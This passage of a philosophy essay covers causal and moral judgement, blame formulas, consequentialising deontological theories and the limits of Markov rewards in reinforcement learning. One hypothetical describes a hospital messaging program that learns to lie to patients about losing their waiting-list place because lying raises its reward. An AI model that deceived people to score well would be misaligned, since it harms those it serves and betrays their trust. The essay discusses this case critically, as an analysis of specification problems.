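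Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, used two experiments to argue more generally that moral judgements help to produce causal ones. In the scenario for one experiment, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them but professors may not, though in practice both do. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith had caused the problem than that the assistant had. In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe extended the claim to people's understanding of one another's minds.

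If Knobe and Fraser are right, the reduction may be circular. To decide whether the professor is to blame, we ask whether he caused the problem, but our answer depends partly on whether we think he did something wrong.

Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, think the word "cause" may be misleading. They cite research on large collections of English texts which suggests that people most often use the verb to hold someone responsible for something bad. If so, participants who agreed that the professor "caused the problem" were already blaming him. They therefore compared this statement with "Professor Smith took a pen from the receptionist's desk", which also describes a causal process but does not sound like blame. They rewrote the story so that it no longer said who had taken pens, and varied whether professors were allowed to take them. They excluded 55 of the 126 participants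 for failing a comprehension check.

When professors were not allowed to take pens, agreement that Smith had caused the problem averaged 5.32 out of 7, compared with 3.70 when they were allowed. Agreement that he had taken a pen was almost the same in both versions, at 5.82 and 5.97. So the rule affected judgements of whether he had caused the problem, but not of whether he had taken a pen. Further experiments produced the same result with many other causal verbs, but the rule did make a difference when the verb had a negative meaning.

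Schwenkler and Sievers acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair. The shortage depends on what both people did, whereas Smith can take a pen whatever the assistant does. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe explain the original result this way: when someone breaks a rule, we readily imagine what would have happened if he had kept it, so his act stands out as the cause. Their explanation gives no reason to expect a difference in whether people think Smith took a pen. Schwenkler and Sievers designed two later experiments to deal with this problem. Defenders of Hitchcock and Knobe's kind of explanation have since found that people's causal ratings closely follow their views about which alternatives are relevant. Other researchers found that when a person breaks a rule, this affects how much people see him as a cause, but not how much they see the object he used as a cause. That fits the idea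 that participants were assigning blame, since people don't blame objects, but defenders of Hitchcock and Knobe's kind of explanation have offered their own account of this result too.

More recent work suggests that the influence extends beyond the word "cause". In *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgement, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) accept Cushman's finding that wrongness depends mainly on the agent's mind, but add that people may reason backwards from an outcome to what the agent was thinking. Someone who learns that Jenny's partner got burned might decide that Jenny must have foreseen it, and condemn her more for that reason.

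The circle is less serious than it looks for someone deciding what to do. Participants could agree that if either the professor or the assistant had left a pen on the desk, the receptionist would have had one. They disagreed about which of the two deserved to be called the cause. Choosing between acts using V(a) requires knowing only what would happen after each one. But the circle is a real difficulty for a theory that reduces blame to causal judgement, because blame then depends on whether the professor caused the problem. A defender of the theory might reply that the rule about pens is an ordinary fact about the department, which people can know without making a moral judgement. That reply is harder to make about the driver with the cocaine, since a driver's reason for hurrying makes no difference to how the car skids.

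### From a cause to an "ought"

People often seem to move directly from facts to duties, whether or not logic allows it. If Sue is going on safari and malaria pills would protect her, most people will readily conclude that she should take them. Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*, call this "deontic introduction", because the conclusion introduces a word such as "should" that was not in the premises. They break the inference into four steps:

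1. Being protected from malaria is good.
2. Taking the pills will cause Sue to be protected.
3. So taking the pills is good.
4. So Sue should take the pills.

Yudkowsky was referring to the third step when he said that value flows backward along arrows of causality. In earlier experiments, the same researchers found that people withdraw the conclusion if they learn that the pills contain only sugar. Learning this removes the second step but does not affect the first.

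Elqayam and colleagues asked whether people also reason this way in moral dilemmas. In one of their stories, Ben is an anthropologist living with a religious sect whose members have scurvy because their beliefs severely restrict eating fruit and vegetables. He could cure them by persuading them to change their diet. Participants rated how right it would be to do this and how right it would be to respect the sect's beliefs. They also rated how strongly conclusions such as "Ben should get the sect members to eat more fruit and vegetables" followed from the story.

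The first experiment used three such stories. The researchers recruited 116 people online and kept the answers of 95. Some participants also learned that the sect members had a rare allergy, so that fruit and vegetables could kill them. These participants thought it much less right to change the diet, and were less willing to conclude that Ben should do it. Their view of whether Ben should respect the sect's beliefs did not change significantly. Other participants learned instead that anthropologists have a professional code requiring such respect. They also became less favourable to changing the diet, and their ratings of respect again stayed about the same.

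In a second experiment, the researchers interfered with the causal link. Some participants read that the sect's staple shellfish stops the body absorbing vitamin C, so a better diet would not be enough. Others read that Ben could recommend beef liver, which is rich in vitamin C and allowed by the sect's beliefs. Elqayam and colleagues report that, across the two experiments, whatever weakened the inference to "should" also weakened utilitarian judgements but had little effect on judgements based on existing duties.

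This is some of the best evidence that people think in the way the practical reduction describes. But it supports the reduction only for judgements about producing good results, and the researchers include the goodness of the result as a separate first step. They describe the premises as factual "although value-laden".

The study's design may also partly explain the contrast with duty. News of an allergy gives people a reason to reconsider the diet, but no reason to doubt that the sect's beliefs deserve respect. A fairer test would also undermine the duty, for example by revealing that the sect had recently made up its beliefs to annoy Ben. If people then thought respect less important, judgements of duty would also turn out to depend on facts, though not on facts about effects. With only 18 to 28 people in each group, the researchers could also easily have missed a small change.

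### Putting a number on blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness makes it easier to see which parts of such a judgement are causal. Suppose that someone does a, could have done b instead, and a bad outcome o follows. In the notation used for V(a), the first thing to calculate is how much more likely she made the outcome:

d = P(o | a) − P(o | b)

If the result is negative, we set d to zero. We then reduce d if the alternative would have cost her more:

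blame = d × (N − extra cost of b) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less a given cost excuses her. If she had several alternatives, we calculate the result for each and take the highest.

In one of their examples, six people will die if a woman leaves a lever alone. If she pulls it, the first five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. She leaves it alone. For each of the first five deaths, d is 1 − 1 = 0, so she bears no blame. For the sixth, d is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. We can also suppose that the lever is hot and would burn her hand.

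| Input | Figure | What kind of input it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sixth person dies if she does nothing | 1 | Causal |
| Chance that the sixth person dies if she pulls the lever | 0.2 | Causal |
| Extra cost to her of pulling it | 5 | A utility |
| N | 20 | A choice about how much cost should excuse |

Her degree of blame for the sixth death is 0.8 × (20 − 5)/20 = 0.6. If we think a burnt hand is a better excuse and set N at 10, her degree of blame falls to 0.4, even though the facts about the lever, the six people and her hand are the same.

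A reductionist could treat the cost as a fact about what she prefers, but N is harder to explain this way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective". The probabilities are not purely factual either. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and his patient dies, they think we should use the probabilities he ought to have had after reading them, so we must first decide what a doctor ought to read.

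The formula also assumes the outcome is bad. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom goes on living. Bob could have shot him with no loss to himself, so d is 1 and Bob gets the highest possible degree of blame for Tom's survival. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice this and offer a separate definition of praise for good outcomes. But the causal model is the same whether Tom's survival is good or bad, so someone has to decide which definition to use.

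They define intention separately, because under the formula the person who diverts the tram is fully blameworthy for the one death even though she did not intend it. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if she would not have acted had her act made no difference to it. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who will be having lunch with Sibella. He would still have planted it if it could not have hurt Sibella, so he does not intend her death. If he had planted the same bomb wanting them both dead, he would have intended both deaths. The definition therefore depends on the agent's preferences as well as on causes. This fits Cushman's finding that desires matter, but further experiments are needed to test whether people's judgements follow these formulas.

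### What the experiments can tell us about right and wrong

Even if everyone judged acts only by their effects, they could all be mistaken, just as many people wrongly think a coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. Cushman's finding that people care about Jenny's state of mind does not refute consequentialism, because most consequentialists propose a standard for acts rather than describe how people judge them. The finding counts more against the theory that "wrong" means "having bad effects", because a theory of meaning has to fit how people use the word.

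Experiments can still give us reasons to distrust particular judgements. The hazelnuts in Smith's salad had nothing to do with what Brown tried to do, yet they seem to have led some participants to think Brown should not go to prison. Most of those participants would probably be embarrassed to learn this. But our judgement that the hazelnuts are irrelevant to what Brown deserves does not come from the experiment. People share no such judgement about the two drunk drivers. Some think it unfair that Peter should go to prison for his bad luck, while others think that killing a child matters in itself. Cushman's percentages explain why many people feel torn, but a court cannot work out from them how long Peter's sentence should be.

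Perhaps we should give more weight to judgements that people make after careful thought. In *Philosophy's New Challenge*, Pinillos, Smith and colleagues use this idea to defend philosophers against some critics, who argue that philosophers' intuitions are unreliable because they differ from those of ordinary people. Ordinary people tend to say that a company director harmed the environment intentionally if he knew that a profitable process would damage it, but they are less willing to say that he helped it intentionally if he knew that the process would benefit it. Pinillos and colleagues found that people who answer under better conditions for thinking are more likely to agree with the philosophers. This is a reasonable defence if better conditions lead to truer answers. We can test whether they do for a prediction about welding by checking whether the partner's hand gets burned, but we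 have no similar way to check a judgement about how much blame Jenny deserves.

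## Can every moral view be restated as a ranking of outcomes?

Cushman's participants judged Jenny by what she believed and wanted as well as by what happened to her partner's hand. Most people also think it matters who does a thing, since killing someone seems worse than failing to stop somebody else from killing. A theory based only on outcomes appears to leave out who acts. But a consequentialist may reply that an outcome includes everything that would be true if the agent acted, possibly including that she killed someone. To consequentialise a moral theory is to restate it as a ranking of outcomes that implies the same verdicts on acts.

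### One killing to prevent five

In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses, criminals will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Suppose that a gang makes this threat to Laura. Many people think she must refuse, and we can try to restate their view in three steps:

1. Take the theory's verdicts. Laura must not kill one person, even to save five.
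2. Describe each outcome so that it includes who did what. If Laura agrees, she kills one person. If she refuses, the gang kills five.
3. Rank the outcomes so that those of permitted acts come above those of forbidden ones. Here, "the gang kills five" has to come above "Laura kills one".

The second step relies on a very broad notion of consequence. Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* quotes the philosopher James Dreier, who named the procedure, as saying that one consequence of my lying is that I have told a lie. My lying did not cause that fact, so Dreier calls it a "constitutive" consequence. Similarly, Laura's act would cause a man's death, but it would not cause her to have killed him, because the act would itself be the killing.

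The third step is harder. If a killing is equally bad whoever commits it, five killings are worse than one, so Laura ought to kill one person to prevent five killings. If everyone counted a killing by Laura as 100 times worse than any other, she would no longer have to kill, but her neighbour Marco would have to kill 99 people if that were the only way to stop her from killing one. Consequentialisers therefore let the ranking vary with the agent, so that Laura gives extra weight to her own killings and Marco to his.

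Even this does not fully reproduce the prohibition. Suppose Laura belongs to the gang, and knows that if she refuses to kill one person today, she will lose her nerve next week and kill five others. Most people who accept the prohibition think she must still refuse today. But if all her killings carry extra weight, she ought to kill one person now to avoid killing five later. To match their view, the ranking must give extra weight only to a killing she would commit now. The table shows how Laura would score the outcomes today on each ranking, if an ordinary killing counts as −1 and one with extra weight as −100.

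| Outcome | Neutral | Relative to the agent | Relative to the agent and the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura kills one person today | −1 | −100 | −100 |
| Laura refuses, and the gang kills five | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Laura refuses, and kills five people herself next week | −5 | −500 | −5 |

The neutral ranking requires Laura to kill, whether the gang or she herself would otherwise kill the five. The ranking relative only to the agent requires her to refuse if the gang would kill them, but to kill if she would otherwise kill them herself. Only the ranking relative to both the agent and the time requires her to refuse in both cases.

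The drawback is that by next week, the extra weight will have moved to the killings she is then about to commit. Having killed one person the week before would count as −1 and killing five now as −500, so she will wish she had killed the one. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, points out that someone who believes in the prohibition may find such values hard to accept. They make one killing 100 times worse than another that differs only in its date.

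### The claim that any theory will fit

Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, gave the basic method. If a theory says not to break promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the theory allows no exceptions, so that Laura must refuse even when 101 lives are at stake, we give the broken promise or the killing a weight that no amount of other good can match. Dreier concluded that every moral view is consequentialist, and that the important division is between theories that give everyone the same aims and those that give different people different aims. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argued more cautiously that we can consequentialise any plausible theory.

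Accounting for permissions takes more than a single ranking of outcomes. Suppose you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache. Most people think you may take the aspirin or give it away, but if we rank outcomes by total pain, you have to take it. Theodore Sider's "self/other utilitarianism" allows both by using two rankings, one of how good each outcome is overall and one of how good it is for everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Taking the aspirin is better overall and giving it away is better for everyone else, so both are permissible.

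In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown argues that some moral theories cannot be restated as rankings of outcomes. In his model, an agent i chooses from a finite set A of possible worlds, each the complete history that would follow from one of the acts open to her. R_i(A) is the set of worlds that a theory permits her to choose. Brown counts the theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that, in every choice, R_i(A) is the set of highest-ranked worlds in A. A complete ranking compares every pair of worlds, allows ties and contains no cycles.

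Brown proved that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** R_i(A) = R_j(A) for all agents i and j and every set A. People with the same options may do the same things.
- **No moral dilemmas:** R_i(A) is never empty. Something is always permissible.
- **Dominance:** if x and y both belong to A and to B, and x is in R_i(A) but y is not, then y is not in R_i(B). If y is ever wrong when x is right, then y is wrong whenever x is available.

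These conditions are enough because we can build the ranking from choices between two worlds, counting x as at least as good as y if the agent may choose x when y is the only alternative. If there are no dilemmas, this ranking compares every pair. Dominance rules out circles like the one in Iris's preferences about holidays. Suppose a theory permitted only Rome in a choice between Rome and Paris, only Paris between Paris and Oslo, and only Oslo between Oslo and Rome. If all three were available, dominance would make Rome wrong because of Oslo, Paris wrong because of Rome, and Oslo wrong because of Paris. Nothing would be permissible, which contradicts the second condition. Agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

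The prohibition on killing violates agent neutrality. If Laura and Marco each have to choose between a world where only Laura kills someone and a world where only Marco does, the prohibition requires each of them to choose the world where the other kills.

A theory that absolutely forbids breaking promises allows moral dilemmas. If Helen has promised to play in Leeds and in Cardiff on the same evening, everything she can do is wrong. But any ranking of a finite number of outcomes puts at least one at the top. Dreier answers that a theory with such dilemmas is not plausible, so consequentialisers need not restate it. Martin Peterson suggests ranking the outcomes in a circle, so that each is worse than another, but Brown does not accept a circle as a ranking.

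Some less demanding forms of utilitarianism violate dominance. Suppose a theory permits any act that produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as each alternative. If Laura's options are worth 100, 80 and 120, she must produce at least 96, so the act worth 80 is wrong and the act worth 100 is right. If we replace the act worth 120 with one worth 60, she only has to produce 80, so the act worth 80 is now right even though the act worth 100 is still available. Sider's theory also violates dominance.

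The first condition matters most for Laura. Brown considered the obvious objection that he had merely ruled out rankings that vary with the agent. A single ranking that covered every agent would have to compare Laura's place in one world with Marco's place in another. Nobody ever chooses between those, so we could reorder them without changing any verdict, and there would be more than one ranking. Brown concluded that a theory like Laura's gives each person something different to maximise, rather than requiring everyone to maximise the good.

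This is a good reason not to call what Laura maximises "the good", but no reason to think that the table fails. If we ask only whether each agent at each time has a ranking that reproduces the verdicts, we don't need the first condition, and the same construction works with the other two. So we can restate the prohibition on killing, though not as a single ranking for everyone. Brown thought it good news for consequentialism that some theories do not fit, because a doctrine compatible with every moral view would have no content.

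### Whether the ranking explains anything

Dreier's *In Defense of Consequentializing* argues that only a theory's verdicts matter. On this view, a prohibition and a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts are the same view in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

But moral theories are also meant to explain their verdicts. A Kantian may say that Laura must not kill the man because she would be using him as a mere means. According to the restated theory, she must not kill him because the outcome in which she does so ranks lower. Yet we ranked it lower because the original theory forbade the killing, so its low rank cannot explain why the killing is forbidden. Similarly, a pupil's place near the top of a list arranged by marks cannot explain her high mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar objection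 to Ross and E. F. Carritt, who argued that if we think broken promises are bad, it is only because we already think it wrong to break them.

We can also restate outcome-based theories as duty-based ones. To turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory, we need only claim that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure. Benjamin Sachs suggests listing a separate command for each of a theory's verdicts, such as "don't kill Jones". Baumann calls this "deontologizing" and notes that such a list hardly looks like a theory until we add a principle that explains the commands. If we can restate each kind of theory as the other, then being able to restate a theory in terms of outcomes does not show that outcomes are more fundamental than duties.

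Restating moral views as rankings of outcomes does not support the causal reduction either. Every column of the table assumes the same causal facts about the gang and the people it threatens. The columns differ only in v, the value of each outcome in the formula V(a). Nobody could find out by studying gangs that a killing by Laura today should count as −100. The restated theory also does not judge acts by their effects alone, because it counts the fact that Laura has killed someone, which is not an effect of her killing.

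### The thought that one should do what is best

Some consequentialisers believe the restated theory rather than just using it as convenient notation. They deny that they derive the ranking from the duties. They think the theory captures the attractive idea that it is always permissible to do what is best. Since Laura's ranking is not neutral, they usually replace "best" with "the outcome the agent ought to prefer". They add that anyone who acts intentionally is trying to make the world go a certain way, even if she only wants it to be one in which she goes for a run. It is then natural to suppose that her reasons for acting come from her reasons for wanting the world to go that way.

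For this reply to work, we need some grasp of what people ought to prefer that does not depend on what they ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of people from drowning, and my child is in the smaller group. I ought to prefer that he rescue my child's group, even if I think he ought to rescue the larger one. The two kinds of judgement can also conflict when both are about the same person. Suppose a theory says that a father ought to hand his daughter over to the police, but we think he ought to prefer the outcome in which he does not. Someone who wants to consequentialise the theory has to give up one of these judgements. Consequentialising is therefore more than a change of notation, but it may not preserve all the theory's original verdicts.

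Consequentialisers say that Laura ought to prefer the gang killing five people to killing one herself, because a person has a special responsibility for what she herself does. Christopher Howard objects that this gives her the wrong reason. She should refuse because of the man in front of her, not because she wants to avoid being a killer. Consequentialisers can answer that the man's value explains why she ought to prefer not to kill him, which in turn explains why killing him would be wrong. That is consistent, but the middle step seems unnecessary. If the man's value can give Laura a reason to prefer one history of the world to another, it is unclear why it cannot directly give her a reason not to shoot him.

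Schroeder adds that Dreier's argument and Portmore's are incompatible. If "best" just means "most worthy of choice", as Dreier suggests, then nobody can deny that we may always choose what is best, so that claim can't make consequentialism more attractive than its rivals. If "best" means something more, someone can intelligibly say that we should sometimes not do what is best. Schroeder's example is a theory described by Robert Nozick, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can trade one creature's happiness against another's, but the rule about sacrifice only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who accepts the theory can reasonably say that happiness makes outcomes better and that the rule limits how we may pursue it.

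### Foot on good states of affairs

In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985), Philippa Foot tried to explain why utilitarianism keeps attracting people who reject its verdicts. She thought they could not shake the idea that nobody could be right to prefer the worse of two states of affairs. It seems perverse to insist on an outcome once we accept that another would be better overall, so Foot questioned whether we understand what "a better state of affairs" means here.

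A nurse's meaning is clear enough when she says that it would be better if more patients recovered. She wishes people well and is describing what someone with that wish would hope for. But for Foot, benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what a benevolent person may aim at. Among the outcomes of acts that justice permits, the best is the one a benevolent person would most want. If justice forbids Laura to kill the man to save the five, we cannot assume that his death and their survival would still be the best outcome in some sense that is independent of the virtues and can overrule justice.

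This would explain why Laura does not seem perverse when she refuses. She can say that she wants the five to live but may not kill him to save them, without conceding that killing him would be best. Dreier took up Foot's suspicion but drew almost the opposite conclusion. He thought that if we have no idea of a good outcome that is independent of what we ought to choose, we are free to describe any theory's choices as choices of the best outcome.

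A consequentialist can answer Foot by considering someone who has nothing to decide. A stranger hears on the radio that either Laura has killed one person or the gang has killed five, but the newsreader does not yet know which. He can hope only one person is dead, even if he thinks Laura would have acted wrongly. His hope makes sense, so people can compare outcomes even when one outcome involves an injustice. Sergio's case suggests the same, because a parent can judge which rescue to hope for without deciding which one Sergio ought to attempt.

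This seems right, and it makes Foot's claim that we cannot understand the comparison hard to accept in its strongest form. But the stranger's hope sounds very much like benevolence, and Foot could say that he is hoping for what a kind person hopes for. Although we understand the stranger's hope, the consequentialist still has to show that Laura must act on it.

### Williams on George and Jim

Bernard Williams raised a different objection in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). If only outcomes matter, he argued, a person is as responsible for what she fails to prevent as for what she does. He called this negative responsibility and tested the idea with hypothetical cases about two men.

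George is a chemist who badly needs work, has a family to support and is in poor health. A colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will pursue the research more eagerly. Jim is a traveller who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot 20 villagers. As a favour to his guest, the captain offers to free the other 19 if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, the soldiers will shoot all 20.

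Utilitarians will say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams suspected that they were right about Jim. He objected mainly to how they reach the answer, and to their thinking it obvious. They count George's opposition to the weapons only as one more factor in how good the results will be, alongside his family's needs and the other man's enthusiasm. If the total favours the job, George has to set aside a conviction he has built his life around, because of what somebody else would do. Williams thought this made the agent a channel that takes in everyone's projects and puts out the best decision. He called it an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and the commitments that make him who he is.

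We use V(a) to compare what will happen if George takes the job with what will happen if he refuses. The difficulty is that this comparison leaves out the fact that the weapons research would be his own work, unless we include that fact in v.

Consequentialisers do this. They justify Laura's ranking by appealing to a special responsibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Williams in support of it. George can likewise rank an outcome in which he develops weapons below one in which another man develops them faster, and the theory will then permit him to refuse. But this answers only Williams's doubt about the verdict. If George consults the ranking and finds that refusal comes top, he has still treated his conviction as a number to weigh against others.

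Another answer is that consequentialism sets a standard for judging acts, not a method for George to decide by. As Brown points out, aiming directly at the best results may be a bad way to achieve them. Scientists who firmly refuse certain kinds of work may do more good over a lifetime than scientists who recalculate with every job offer. So a consequentialist can encourage George to have convictions and to act on them without calculating. This is a good reply to the charge that consequentialists must always calculate the results of each choice. But if taking this job would have the best results, the neutral theory still implies that George does wrong by refusing, however admirable his character.

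The most persuasive answer is that the villagers have projects and commitments too, and 19 who could have been saved will die if Jim refuses. In Williams's version, they are begging him to accept. A consequentialist can say this without thinking that Jim should find it easy to shoot. Richard Yetter Chappell (2024), in *Consequentialism: core and expansion*, argues that a utilitarian about action may still need other standards to make sense of the rest of our moral lives, including character and blame. On such a view, Jim ought to shoot, but we might think less of him if he did so without horror.

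This answer is weaker for George. Jim can see the people who will die if he declines, whereas George knows only that some research will probably go faster if he refuses. A utilitarian may say that slowing the research is a smaller and less certain benefit, and that George should weigh it accordingly. But people who sympathise with George usually think he can know exactly how little his refusal would achieve and still have a good reason to refuse.

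## What follows for objectives defined only by outcomes?

Williams objected to treating George as a mere channel for producing the best results, but some engineers try to build programs that are exactly that. In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of training artificial intelligence, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to choose the actions that bring the largest total. If the reward depends only on results, with no separate condition on how the program reaches them, the program has an outcome-defined objective.

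This arrangement implements the practical reduction in a machine. In the formula V(a), the program learns the probabilities and its designers supply the values. Suppose a hospital lets such a program write to patients and rewards it for every appointment they keep. The program learns that patients turn up more reliably when it falsely warns them that they will lose their place on the waiting list if they don't, so it sends that warning.

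Moore would have said that the designers left something valuable, such as patients' trust, out of the score, or that the program failed to predict the damage to it. On his view, nothing else would need fixing once both mistakes were corrected. Ross would have expected a further fault, because a lie will sometimes score slightly higher than the truth however much weight trust is given, and the program will then lie. Kant would have added that the patients never had a chance to agree to being managed in this way.

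Someone who accepts the full reduction should expect a program with enough causal knowledge to work out for itself that the lie is bad. Critics expect the program to learn only what people approve of. Watching the program would not settle the matter, because it might go on lying in either case. Even if it knew that the lie was bad, it might not care, just as Victor did not care that he ought to treat his factory's waste, though he knew it.

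### The cost of finding the best act

Moore thought people could not identify their duty without knowing the whole future. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) describes a difficulty that would remain even if they did know it. Its example is a customer at a salad bar who can tell at once how any combination of ingredients would taste. To be sure of the best salad, she has to consider every combination, because ingredients that are delicious separately, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, may be horrible together. With n ingredients there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 ingredients. At one combination a second, she would need about 34 years.

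The hospital faces the same problem if it can choose among 30 measures, such as evening clinics and text reminders, whose effects depend on one another. Even a computer that checks a billion combinations a second, which could deal with 30 measures in about a second, would take 13 days for 50 and about 37 years for 60. Computer scientists call a problem tractable, roughly, if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. The number of steps needed to check every combination grows faster than any such power, and most computer scientists believe that no method could solve all problems of this kind tractably.

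So besides learning the probabilities and obtaining the values, a maximiser must find the act that scores highest. Stenseke finds that consequentialists also face obstacles in working out causes from uncertain evidence and in planning when the world changes or is partly hidden.

Stenseke finds that duty-based methods also run into trouble. A program can quickly compare a message with a list of 30 prohibitions, since it has to look at each only once. But rules can be very general, the right act may depend on what other agents will do, and a program has to reason logically about obligations and work out what the words in a rule mean. Some of these problems are undecidable, meaning that no program could solve every case. He treats virtue ethics as learning from experience, and finds that this can also demand more than any learner could manage. He concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible,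 though he sees advantages in mixing rules with calculation.

These results concern the worst cases. Many real problems have a structure that makes them easier, and a hospital does not need the very best combination of measures. The results also do not refute consequentialism as a standard for right acts, since a standard need not be a method of deciding. However, they count against the hope that designers could write down the right values and leave a powerful enough computer to calculate the rest. If the program has to take short cuts, someone must decide which ones are acceptable, because a short cut may save a great deal of time by ignoring, for example, patients with rare diseases.

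### Treating like cases alike

Many researchers in reinforcement learning have assumed that a suitable reward can express any goal. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagined that Alice has a task in mind and must choose rewards that will lead Bob, a learning program, to do it. The rewards are "Markov", meaning that each depends only on the current situation and what Bob does next. They proved that for some tasks no such rewards exist.

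Their main example uses only two situations and two actions. Suppose a housing office uses a program to decide applications from Ann and then from Ben, whose circumstances are identical. The office may grant both applications or refuse both, but it must not treat Ann and Ben differently. Let a and b be the rewards for granting and refusing Ann's application, and c and d the rewards for granting and refusing Ben's. In this field, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, so there are four possible policies.

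| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant both | a + c | Yes |
| Refuse both | b + d | Yes |
| Grant Ann's, refuse Ben's | a + d | No |
| Refuse Ann's, grant Ben's | b + c | No |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the other two. Suppose both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total, M. Then the unacceptable ones add up to 2M as well, and since neither can exceed M, each must earn exactly M. The program therefore has no reason to avoid treating Ann and Ben differently. It does not help to let the acceptable policies earn different totals, because two numbers cannot both be larger than two others with the same sum. (Abel and colleagues require a different action in each situation, but swapping the names of the actions in one of them gives this case.)

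Alice could avoid the problem by telling the program to grant every application. But that would rule out refusals, which the office is allowed to make, only because she could not use rewards to express what the office is forbidden to do.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for the general case. We must be able to list the best actions for each situation separately, and every policy that always chooses from those lists must count as best. In the housing office, "grant" and "refuse" would both be on the lists, so the mixed policies would count as best too. The same condition prevents the designers from requiring a hospital to toss a coin when two patients have an equal claim to the last bed, as many people think it should. If giving each patient an even chance is best, both actions are on the list, so giving the bed to the first patient is just as good.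 The designers could make tossing a coin a separate action with its own reward, but they would then be rewarding how the hospital decides, regardless of who gets the bed.

Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly all of the many small artificial environments they tested. For each environment, usually one with four situations and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether rewards could express each set. Rewards failed most often when the acceptable policies differed a lot from one another. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method for telling whether suitable rewards exist in a given environment, and for constructing them if they do. Alice may still need to know which environment Bob will work in, because a task can have suitable rewards in each of two environments but none that suit both.

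### What memory repairs and what it costs

The housing office can solve its problem by letting the program remember what it decided about Ann. Ben's application then becomes two situations, depending on whether Ann's succeeded. If the program earns 1 for giving Ben the same answer as Ann and 0 otherwise, both acceptable policies earn 1 and the others earn 0.

With ten identical applicants, the program would face ten situations if it remembered nothing, and 1,023 if it remembered every earlier decision. It only needs to remember the first decision, which reduces the number to 19. But if there are ten kinds of applicant, arriving in any order, it has to remember for each kind whether it has granted an application, refused one or not yet decided, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible memories.

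A "reward machine" remembers only what the rewards depend on, by moving between a few internal states as events occur. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a mining program later earns a reward of 1 if it collected gold and 1.1 if it collected platinum. The paper extends the idea to rewards that vary by chance, as they would if the purity of the ore varied. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) points out another drawback of adding memory, which is that what a program learns with one memory does not carry over to the same situation with a different memory. The housing program might learn how long Ben's paperwork takes after Ann's success and have to learn it again after her failure, although the paperwork is the same.

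The designers must also know in advance which past events matter. Including those events is much like consequentialising, because both restore a moral distinction by adding to the description of what happens. A program can treat Ted's promise to Ed as Ross did if its situation includes "I promised Ed" and the designers have already decided that promises count. The reward for helping Ed then depends on the promise, which helping him does not cause.

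Memory will not help with another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which a program never reaches one of the two situations. Alice cares what it would do there, but its choice makes no difference to the total reward. Kant's shopkeeper presents the same problem, because he and an honest man would get the same score for their conduct unless cheating became profitable. A Kantian will say that the score leaves out what matters most about the two men. Designers also have a practical reason to care, since they may later move the program to a place where it does reach that situation.

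### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treated a goal as a set of preferences between whole histories, or between gambles on them. They set aside the shopkeeper's case by assuming that two policies that always lead to the same histories are equally good. They then proved that Markov rewards can express the preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Any two options must be comparable, preferences must be transitive, adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options must not change which is better, and a gamble between the best and the worst of three outcomes must, at some odds, be exactly as good as the middle one.

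The fifth condition concerns time. It implies that the value u of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t), a number between 0 and 1, determines how much everything after it counts. The first step can therefore make later differences matter less, but it can never reverse them. The housing office needs a reversal. After the program grants Ann's application, granting Ben's has to be better than refusing it, and after it refuses hers, granting his has to be worse.

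If a goal meets only the first four conditions, we can still reward each step by how much it adds to the value of the whole history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

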